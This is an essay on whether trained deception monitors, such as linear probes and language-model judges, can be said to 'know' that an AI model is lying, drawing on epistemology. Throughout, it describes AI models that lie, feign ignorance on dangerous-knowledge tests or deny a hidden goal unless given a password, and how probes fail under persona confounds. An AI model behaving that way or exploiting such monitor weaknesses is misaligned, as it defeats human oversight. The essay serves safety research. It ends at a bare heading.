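# Whether Learned Monitors Know the Hidden Properties They Detect

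## What a learned monitor is, and what knowing would require

A learned monitor is a trained detector for a hidden property of an AI system, meaning a fact that nobody observes directly, such as that a chatbot's answer was a lie or that a model failed a test on purpose. The system being checked is called the monitored model. The detector receives only a proxy signal, which correlates with the hidden property but is distinct from it, and converts that signal into a score or a verdict. Most of the interest in such detectors comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that a model could conceal its aims during evaluation and do harm once in use.

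Researchers often describe these tools in terms of knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell titled their 2023 paper on an early detector *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind today's chatbots). Hannon observes in *Knowledge, Concept of* that people speak of knowing far more often than of justification or reliability. Whether "know" is the right word for detectors depends partly on how they work and partly on what knowledge is.

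### Signals and monitors

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (several thousand in large models), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that modify them. At the end it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them, though a single number rarely means anything by itself.

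Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, called the chain of thought, but it is not a record of the underlying computation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can do part of their reasoning implicitly while the written version looks harmless.

The simplest monitor that works on activations is the linear probe. It multiplies each entry of an activation vector h by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

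score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Take a toy vector with two entries, h = (2, −1), weights w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.6. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the score is about 0.62. A real probe differs only in having thousands of weights. Researchers find the weights by logistic regression: they collect activations from examples that carry a label y (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest), and an algorithm searches for the w and b that make the following sum, over all examples with scores s, as small as possible:

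−Σ [ y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s) ]

The sum grows quickly when the probe is confidently wrong. An added penalty on large weights usually keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in a small data set. The result is one direction in activation space along which the labelled examples separate.

Another kind of monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro the whole exchange, including the chain of thought, except for the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation). They removed the system prompt so that the judge could not read an order to lie. The judge graded its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a grade of 8 or more counted as a lie. Unlike a probe, such a monitor has broad background knowledge, but it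 has access only to text. The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, the transcript may contain no evidence of it.

Researchers can also ask the monitored model itself. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics but sometimes answer correctly on the same topics. In a test called confession, they asked the model whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements. In another, called classification, they showed the model its own response as if another system had written it. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful responses flagged and the share of truthful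 ones not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. Classification reached 86.3% on Qwen3-32B and 83.2% on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Confession reached 75.3% on the larger model but only 34.4% on the smaller, which confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. A linear probe on the same responses reached 71.3% for the larger model and 82.7% for the smaller.

Cooney and colleagues combined the methods by training a probe on the activations at the token where a model answers yes or no when asked whether it has just lied.

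### Thresholds and error rates

To use a monitor's scores, someone picks a threshold, and the monitor flags everything above it. Suppose two deceptive replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, the monitor flags one of the two deceptive replies and none of the honest ones. Its true positive rate, or how often it flags cases that have the property, is then 50%. Its false positive rate, or how often it flags cases that don't have the property, is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both deceptive replies but also flags one of the three honest ones.

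The usual summary that doesn't depend on a threshold is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The five replies form six such pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three honest scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the monitor ranks every pair in the wrong order.

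The base rate is the share of cases with the hidden property in the setting where the monitor is used. If 10 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, the base rate is 0.1%. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, even when both error rates stay fixed.

### A deception probe step by step

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a linear probe could detect when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, was being deceptive. Several groups have since rebuilt the probe, so its workings and weak points are unusually well documented.

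To build the training data, the researchers took simple true statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and placed each one after two different instructions. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers inserted the statements themselves, as though they were the model's replies, and then discarded the last five tokens. Natarajan and colleagues explain that they were cut because at "The blue whale is the", the sentence is not yet true or false, so the probe has to pick up whatever the instruction changed inside the model. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the instruction from the activations at the remaining tokens.

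Every example in this training set is a true sentence, and its label records which instruction came before it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, a 2025 paper whose probes were trained in the same way, describes the hope that the difference between the two sets of activations captures something like an intent to continue truthfully or deceptively. Other data sets label examples differently. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses one in which each example is a question with the model's own reply. The reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. What should count as deception is itself disputed. Goldowsky-Dill's group tried a second training set, made of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a motive either to tell the truth or to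 deceive someone.

They tested the probe in richer situations, where Llama itself produced the deception. In one it played a dishonest car salesman, in another it played a trading agent that used an insider tip and hid the fact, and in a third it feigned ignorance on a test of dangerous knowledge. The probe scores each token of a reply, and the reply's score is the average. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the probe on ordinary chat unrelated to deception and chose the score that 1% of the exchanges exceeded. The reproduction by Casademunt and colleagues used 1,000 everyday exchanges from the public Alpaca data set, so about ten of them could trigger the alarm.

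The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets, and at the chosen threshold the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". They had noticed that the probe sometimes fires because a reply discusses deception, not because the reply is deceptive. The 1% false positive rate was measured on ordinary chat, and the rate may well be higher for honest replies about fraud or honest replies from a model that has an incentive to deceive.

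Later checks have been mixed. Casademunt's group obtained an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-play test, with 86.7% of deceptive replies caught, and took this as confirmation of the original. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. The code pooled individual token scores from all the chats and took the 99th percentile, but a 1% rate over replies requires averaging the scores within each reply first. With the corrected procedure, the share caught on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC does not involve a threshold, so this correction does not change it.

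In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and again in the role of people who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther. The probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.862. But the false answers all followed persona prompts and the true ones all followed neutral prompts, so a detector that registered only the prompt would have done well. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, the AUROC dropped to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. Natarajan and colleagues built the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 on one set of straightforward lies and 0.374 on a set where the model contradicts known facts under pressure.

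### The conditions on knowledge

Philosophers usually study sentences of the form "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is a proposition. Here p is something like "this reply is deceptive", a claim about a single reply, not a detector's average record. The traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, has three conditions: p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing it.

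Under the truth condition, if the probe flags an honest reply, nobody knows that the reply was deceptive, however good the probe's record. Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something fairly probable. A detector outputs a number like 0.62, and it is not obvious what in the detector would correspond to outright belief. Justification excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. Philosophers disagree about what justification consists in. Evidentialists tie it to the believer's evidence, while process reliabilists tie it to whether the process behind the belief tends to produce true beliefs. The choice matters for detectors because a probe could in principle be accurate without having anything that resembles reasons.

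Most epistemologists think that knowledge needs all of these conditions and something more. The encyclopedia quotes a case from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770. On a hot day, a traveller mistakes a mirage for water, walks over, and happens to find water there under a rock. The belief is true and the traveller has reason to hold it, but the mirage has nothing to do with the real water. Philosophers have proposed many ways to define the extra condition, and none has won wide acceptance. It is safer to say only that something must connect the belief to the fact, so that being right is not luck. A probe is in a position close to the traveller's if it responds to persona prompts on data where persona prompts and falsehoods always occur together.

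"Know" may also have a weaker sense that requires only true belief, as when a teacher wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Someone deciding how much to rely on a detector's verdict needs the stronger sense.

### Who might know, and what depends on it

The detector itself is one candidate for S. It is hard to take literally the idea that a linear probe knows something, since a probe consists of a list of weights and a constant. The FAR.AI team counts it as an advantage that a probe has no preferences or goals for a scheming model to appeal to. A language model acting as judge is a less clear case, because it can state its verdict in a sentence and give grounds for it.

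The monitored model may also know the hidden property. Most of this research defines lying as stating something one believes to be false, so a model must have a belief in order to lie. The FAR.AI team trained a model to work the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics and to deny having any such goal unless the prompt contained a password. Since the model could still disclose the goal, they think it reasonable to say that it "knows" about it. Cooney's group is more careful about such examples. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about; a model may simply have learned to produce the denial. Even when a monitored model does know something, it doesn't follow that the detector knows it too.

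Nobody doubts that the people who read the verdict can hold beliefs, and they may gain knowledge from the detector even if the detector itself knows nothing, just as people learn the temperature from a thermometer. Whether they do depends largely on what other evidence they have. An engineer who has read only the 95–99% figures and a colleague who has also read about the corrected threshold can look at the same flag and have different grounds for believing it.

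The question matters in practice because a verdict can be used in several ways, and some uses need better grounds than others. An auditor who writes that a model lied has made a flat assertion and can be asked how they know. Opening an investigation requires only reasonable suspicion. Treating a clean verdict as final, so that nobody looks further, probably requires the strongest grounds. Cooney and colleagues draw a related distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and it can be useful even if it tracks only something that correlates with lying. Under the strong hope, its output supports claims with a probability of at least 95%, such as that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, and a safety argument can rest on them. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

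## Whether a detector can hold a belief

There is a short argument that no detector knows anything. Knowing that a reply is deceptive requires believing that it is, and a detector has no beliefs. So a detector does not know that a reply is deceptive, even if its verdicts are always right.

Most epistemologists accept that knowing requires believing. Even David Armstrong, who compared reliable perceivers to thermometers, matched the thermometer's readings with beliefs. Some philosophers disagree, including Colin Radford, who described a man who is sure he never learned any English history but gets many dates right in a quiz while thinking he is guessing. Radford thought the man knew the dates without believing them. The case is disputed, and it gives little support to the idea that a detector could know without believing, because the man presumably did believe the dates when he first learned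 them.

The link between knowledge and belief also supports an argument in the opposite direction, from knowledge to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that language models can name the capital of France, so people naturally take them to know it, and reasons that since knowledge is a kind of belief, the models must have beliefs. This argument depends on taking "know" literally. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann quote Murray Shanahan's point that someone who says Wikipedia knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech. Someone who says a probe knows when a model is lying may also be speaking figuratively.

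### Knowledge as information, or as action

A more radical response is to define knowledge without mentioning belief. Flint (2021) tried to do this in physical terms in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Flint looks for a way to test whether knowledge is accumulating in a given region of a closed physical system without first deciding which parts of the system are agents.

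One candidate is mutual information, the amount by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y,

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit. Suppose half of all replies are deceptive and a detector gives the right verdict on 90% of each kind. Before the verdict there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a reply, and after it about 0.47 bits remain, so the verdict carries 0.53 bits.

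Flint imagines a computer inside a shipping container that searches for an object with its camera and stores the object's location in memory. Over many repetitions with the object in different places, the contents of the memory vary with the location, so the mutual information between them is high. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case. Each photon can disturb the surface slightly, and over time the case also acquires an imprint of the object's location. It seems wrong to say that the case knows where the object is. Similarly, a rock has perfect mutual information with itself, as every object does, but it can't use that information.

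Other disturbances would probably reduce the information in the imprint on the case. Even if they didn't, nobody could use the imprint without extraordinary instruments, whereas the computer can use its memory straight away. Mutual information also does not measure whether a verdict is right. A detector that gave the wrong verdict on 90% of each kind of reply would carry the same 0.53 bits, since a user could reverse all its verdicts, but anyone who believed them would be wrong nine times out of ten.

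A similar difficulty arises in research on probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as estimating the mutual information between a model's internal vectors and some property of a sentence. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Under a mild assumption, the vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself. Part of this reasoning also applies to deception. A given model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about which of its replies are deceptive than the full text does, system prompt included. The model's processing can still change how easily someone can extract the information, and a linear probe succeeds only where a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

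In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), a later post in his sequence, Flint considers defining knowledge by its effects on action. He compares go-karts on a track, one of which uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plans its turn. If someone swapped a right-hand bend for a left-hand one at the last moment, this kart would handle the new bend worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along. Flint treats the drop in performance as a measure of the knowledge the kart had accumulated. Another kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap makes no difference to it. Adding a hard drive that records all its sensor data gives this kart more mutual information with the track than the planning kart has, but doesn't change how it drives.

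A linear probe resembles the kart that bumps into walls. It scores each token from the activations at that token, so if someone switched its input to a different conversation halfway through, it would score the remaining tokens as if it had monitored that conversation from the start. A language model that reads a transcript is more like the planning kart, because the opening affects how it processes the rest. A late switch could leave it with a worse verdict than if it had read only the new conversation from the start.

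Flint also gives a counterexample to the action test. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on it, yet Flint thinks it strange to deny that the map was knowledge. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment that people call it knowledge because they expect maps to be legible to someone nearby. Detector scores written to a log nobody opens are like the unused map. The scores would be the same if software used them to block every flagged reply, so under an action test, whether there is any knowledge would depend on the people and software around the detector. Flint does not claim to have found a final definition of knowledge.

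### Representation and error

Beliefs can be false, and an account of information has to be extended to allow for that. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that p exactly when, under suitable background conditions, its presence gives p a probability of 1. So no state can carry the information that an honest reply is deceptive. And if a detector sometimes flags honest replies, even its correct flags don't carry the information that a reply is deceptive, unless the background conditions exclude the cases where it errs.

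Dretske answered that a state represents p when it has the function of indicating p, and things can fail to perform their functions. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" carries no information about the fuel, but it still misrepresents an empty tank as full, because its function is to indicate the fuel level.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the last criterion, partly on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce success in a particular domain.

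A fuel gauge gets its function from its designers, whereas a probe, whose weights nobody chose by hand, may get one from training. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning, like natural selection, among the processes that stabilise a system's behaviour. On his theory, as Harding describes it, robust behaviour stabilised in this way can count as the system's function. Logistic regression is arguably such a process, as it produced the probe's weights because they made the probe's scores match the labels.

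But a probe's function would then be to match labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe for truth learns most directly to predict the label, which matches the truth only if every label is correct. If some labels are wrong, a probe that reproduces the mistakes has a lower training loss than one that does not. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on true sentences, each labelled by the instruction that came before it. If training alone determined the probe's function, that function would be to indicate an instruction to play a dishonest person, and flagging an honest reply after such an instruction would not be an error.

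Training may not pick out a single property. A well-known example from theories of biological function is the frog, which snaps at any small dark moving object. Where frogs evolved, those objects were usually flies, so natural selection does not settle whether the state in the frog's visual system represents flies or small dark moving objects. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a similar problem for truth probes. A probe would have scored just as well on their data by tracking whether a sentence was true and contained no negation, true and commonly believed, or accepted by the scientific community.

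The people who build a deception probe can still give it the function of indicating deception, just as a gauge is made to indicate pressure. A false alarm is then an error relative to their purpose. That is probably all engineers need to call a detector wrong, but it is a weak basis for saying that the detector has beliefs. On this account, two probes with identical weights would represent different things if one was built to detect deception and the other to detect persona prompts, even though they compute the same number.

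### Applying theories of belief

A system can represent something without believing it. People, for example, represent what they hope for and what they suppose, as well as what they believe. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a proposition represented inside an AI system could be one of its goals or part of its model of the world, with very different results. *Are language models rational?* distinguishes beliefs by their standard of correctness, which is truth, so a false belief is defective because it is false.

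Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which focus on the internal representations that make up beliefs, with dispositionalist theories, which define belief by its correspondence to behaviour. On interpretationist theories, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is part of a suitable interpretation of its behaviour.

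A representationalist would look for an internal state that plays the role of a belief. The only candidate in a linear probe is the weighted sum, which the probe just converts into a score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state inside a language model. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. They did not write these for detectors, but a probe's score would do badly on most of them. The probe can score two replies separately, but it has no state for the claim that at least one of them is deceptive, and it doesn't use either score for anything further.

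A language model that judges transcripts has many interacting internal states, so one of them might meet the requirements for belief. Its written grade does not show whether one does. To find out, researchers would have to examine the judge's own activations, perhaps with another probe, and the same questions would arise about that probe.

Dispositionalists would look at behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a language model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text of similar content, when directly asked about P. Nobody can ask a linear probe anything, and its only relevant disposition is to give high scores to certain vectors. A language model judge can answer a question that is put to it in several wordings, so a researcher can check whether a judge that calls a reply a lie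 also denies that the reply was sincere. Schwitzgebel counts beings with only some of the usual dispositions as borderline believers, and some judges may be among them.

Interpretationists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. A probe's short formula is enough to predict every score, so describing the probe as believing that a reply is deceptive adds little. Nobody can predict a large language model's answers by working through its weights, but saying that the judge "thinks" the model lied about having run a test helps to predict what the judge will answer when asked about the test results. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines how well such descriptions work by assessing whether a model's outputs are compatible with a single underlying belief state. It finds that attributing beliefs can be useful, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results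 and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents (language models embedded in software that lets them plan and act) have beliefs and desires according to every viable interpretationist theory and every viable "narrow" dispositionalist one. It adds that many of these theories imply the same of simpler systems that produce no language. This probably does not extend to a linear probe, because explaining what a probe does never requires attributing a desire to it. *AI Wellbeing* also notes that most theories of belief do not require conscious experience, so a detector's lack of consciousness would not by itself show that it lacks beliefs.

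Shanahan's objection applies to language model judges as well. He argues that a bare language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others, so it cannot have beliefs in the full sense. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit but still need beliefs about companies to earn it, and tracking the truth may similarly help a model predict text. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. The premise that a detector believes nothing is therefore well supported for a linear probe but not safe to assume for a language model judge.

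Scores create a further obstacle to crediting a probe with outright belief. If a reply scores 0.65, it counts as deceptive under a threshold of 0.6 and not under a threshold of 0.7, though nothing in the probe has changed. Nor can one assume that a high score expresses strong conviction. In contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues developed, researchers train a probe without labels on pairs made of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives the statement a score of p and the negation a score of q, training minimises the average over all pairs of

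(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises scores that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises scores near 0.5. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that training therefore pushes the scores towards the extremes, regardless of the monitored model's own confidence.

### Whether the model or the probe holds the information

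A probe might detect what the monitored model believes without holding any beliefs itself. Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that existing methods did this. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe for LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta. They trained the probes on plain statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and tested them on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Including some negated sentences in the training data helped little. Their probes trained by contrast-consistent search reached a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate.

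Passing such tests would still not show whether the monitored model uses the information that the probe extracts or whether that information is merely present in its activations. In the standard framework of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe's performance depends on the model, the probe, and the data used to train the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers of a model may never use a property that a probe can decode, and that a sufficiently complex probe can score well by exploiting noise.

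Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by altering its activations. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could be used to identify from the network's activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than the probe's accuracy alone. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a comparable result for belief. In their example, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity made it recommend the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief. They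 warn that such tests are harder for beliefs than for board positions, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else it is trying to do.

Interventions often show that a probe has found something the model does not rely on. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could decode many task features from the activations of a model that solves Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles, but removing the directions the probes had found affected performance about as much as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into separate features and compares those a probe weights heavily with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features in both groups flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. A model can also rely on activations that a probe can barely read. In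 image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations that changed the answer even though a probe could recover little from them, as well as activations from which a probe could read the count but which no longer affected the answer.

The ambiguity matters when a probe and a model disagree. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the direct answers of two older language models. On CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, a probe on the model GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time, and the model's own answers were right 50.4% of the time. The probe had learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any, so the gap doesn't by itself show that GPT-J knew the truth and said something else. On the other two data sets, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other when both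 were highly confident. CREAK had more such cases, but it also had many in which the probe was wrong.

If a monitor only has to raise alarms, it may not matter whether the model uses the information the monitor detects, as long as the correlation holds. This matters more when claiming that the model lied, because extracting a fact the model never uses with a probe does not show that the model believed its statement was false.

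### Defining belief more broadly

Some researchers stipulate that a classifier's output is a belief. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) do this in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, where they design what they call an epistemic classifier. If a network assigns a photograph to the class "human", it counts as believing that the photograph shows a human. They then define justification in terms of how the input compares with the training data.

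The comparison uses the activations in one or more chosen layers of the network. For each layer, the algorithm collects the labels of the training examples whose activations are close to those of the new input. The justified set is the union of these labels, or empty if any layer has no close examples. The classifier outputs "I know" if the set contains only the network's prediction, "I may know" if it contains the prediction and other labels, and "I don't know" otherwise. As the distance that counts as close shrinks to zero, every output becomes "I don't know" because no examples remain nearby, and as it grows without limit, every output becomes "I may know" because every label falls within range.

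Virani and colleagues left out the truth condition because in practice nobody can check whether a new prediction is true when it is made. A classifier can therefore output "I know" and be wrong. Their method usefully warns when an input is unlike the training data, but it protects less against misleading training data. If every persona prompt in the training set leads to a lie, an honest reply to a persona prompt could have only lies as neighbours, and the classifier would label the reply a lie and output "I know". The method also does not answer the argument that detectors cannot know, because it assigns beliefs to the classifier by definition.

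Chalmers proposes that researchers speak instead of generalised propositional attitudes, which resemble beliefs and goals but do not require a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. A deception probe could similarly represent a reply as deceptive, without having any goal. Chalmers thinks that several notions are close to ordinary belief, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal.

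On this proposal, a detector does have something like a belief. The original argument still holds, because it was about belief in the ordinary sense. But someone could define a broader kind of knowledge to match the broader attitudes, and then ask whether a probe has it. They would have to say what this knowledge requires besides the attitudes, since the thermostat has those too.

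## Whether a detector infers, and what inferential knowledge demands

People often know hidden facts by inferring them from evidence. A detector's verdict that a reply is deceptive looks like this kind of conclusion, drawn from the activations or the transcript. So if the detector knows that the reply is deceptive, it presumably knows this by inference.

Engineers call any run of a trained model on new data "inference", while philosophers use the word more narrowly. In the engineers' sense, every detector infers, even one that gives random verdicts, so we can't tell from this whether a detector knows anything.

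### The taking condition

Paul Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) starts with someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Inference in his sense is reasoning that starts from beliefs and ends by adding or removing some. One belief causing another is not enough. In an example he borrows from Alvin Plantinga, a man believes he sees Aline, which makes him drop his coffee, which leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the stain, but he didn't infer one from the other. Even a direct causal link isn't enough. A depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" may immediately think of all the suffering in the world without inferring the second thought from the first.

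Boghossian thinks that these people don't treat the first thought as support for the second. On his definition, to infer q from p is to judge q because one takes the presumed truth of p to support q. He calls this requirement the taking condition. It allows for bad inferences, since p may be false or may not really support q. It also yields an argument about detectors:

1. Inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, and drawing the conclusion for that reason.
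2. A linear probe does not take anything to support anything.
3. So a linear probe does not infer that a reply is deceptive.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit's argument that simple robots cannot reason because they have no attitudes about how propositions relate to each other. They can't ask themselves whether two claims are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe, and neither can a probe. A probe's weights make its score depend on the activations, but nothing in the probe represents the activations as evidence.

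To support the first premise, Boghossian points out that the taking condition explains why certain inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person who knows the axioms can't simply infer the theorem from them, because without the proof they can't see the axioms as supporting it.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, gives a further reason to deny that machines infer. He argues that epistemology needs a notion of inference on which a thinker bases one belief on another and is responsible for how well they do so. When a machine goes wrong, people at best blame its designers, builders or users, so machines do not infer in this sense.

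### The tortoise and the toddler

Critics of the taking condition often appeal to Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a tortoise. In a version adapted to the rain example, the tortoise accepts that it rained and that if it rained the streets are wet, but will not conclude that the streets are wet. Achilles persuades it to accept a further claim, that if the first two are true then the streets are wet. The tortoise adds this as a third premise but still won't draw the conclusion, because it now wants a claim connecting all three premises to it. Achilles can go on supplying such claims forever. If taking the premises to support the conclusion just means believing one more claim, it seems nobody could ever finish an inference.

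In his earlier paper Boghossian found no satisfactory analysis of taking, and he was inclined to treat following a rule of inference as something that cannot be explained in simpler terms. By 2018 he thought the regress could be stopped, because a thinker can see intuitively that some premises support a conclusion and be guided by this without making another inference. He compares this to the way a tennis player is guided by a standing intention to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the tennis player does make an inference, though unconsciously, from the standing intention and the belief that this ball is coming to the left.

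Smithies also thinks the condition demands too much. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to know by inference that her father is home, but she probably has no concept of one claim supporting another. Boghossian's point about responsibility doesn't settle this, because toddlers act for reasons even though adults don't hold them responsible for their actions either. Wright (2012) also concludes, in a reply to Boghossian's first paper, that we should drop the taking condition.

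I find the toddler example persuasive, but it does little to show that a probe can infer. On Smithies' own account, an inference still needs the right causal dependence between representations of the premises and of the conclusion, and those representations must belong to the thinker, not just to some subsystem. A linear probe has no beliefs to infer from, such as the toddler's belief that the door has opened.

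### Unconscious inference, training and application

The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz thought that perception depends on unconscious inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes his example of touch. If you put two fingers on a table and feel a grain of sand under each, you suppose there are two grains. If you press the fingers together with one grain between them, the same nerves may give the same sensations, but you suppose there is only one grain, because you take the position of your fingers into account without thinking about it.

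In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz wrote that these processes have the form of a syllogism. Many past experiences leave behind a general rule, which acts as the major premise even though the person has forgotten the experiences and may never have put the rule into words. A new sense impression acts as the minor premise. By then Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference", to avoid confusion with an idea of Schopenhauer's that he thought obscure and unjustified.

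A trained probe has much the same structure. The labelled examples shape the weights, and engineers can delete the examples afterwards. A new activation vector corresponds to the fresh impression, and the score to the conclusion. Boghossian would not count this as inference, because he excludes the automatic processes of the visual system, over which the perceiver has no rational control. By contrast, *Literal Perceptual Inference* argues that certain computational models of perception, such as those of Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues, carry out inference in a minimal sense taken from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. These models typically include a part that generates the signals a possible cause would produce. A linear probe has no such part, so the argument would need to be extended to cover linear probes.

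Helmholtz's syllogism also helps separate training a detector from applying it, two steps that people conflate when they say it "concluded" something. Training is an induction from a finite set of examples to a rule for new cases. It can go wrong even when every label is correct, because many rules fit the same examples. Applying the rule is arithmetic, so in the toy probe described earlier, the score of 0.62 follows with certainty from the weights and activations. But it doesn't follow that the reply has a 62% chance of being deceptive. That claim depends on the induction and on whether the new reply resembles the training examples in the ways that matter.

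Whatever reasoning there is about deception mostly happened before the probe scored a reply, when researchers chose the examples and labels, ran the optimiser and decided that the result deserved the name "deception probe". The optimiser found the weights by comparing scores with labels, without any information about what the labels stood for. It is therefore odd to look for inference only when the probe scores a reply.

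### Instruments that learn

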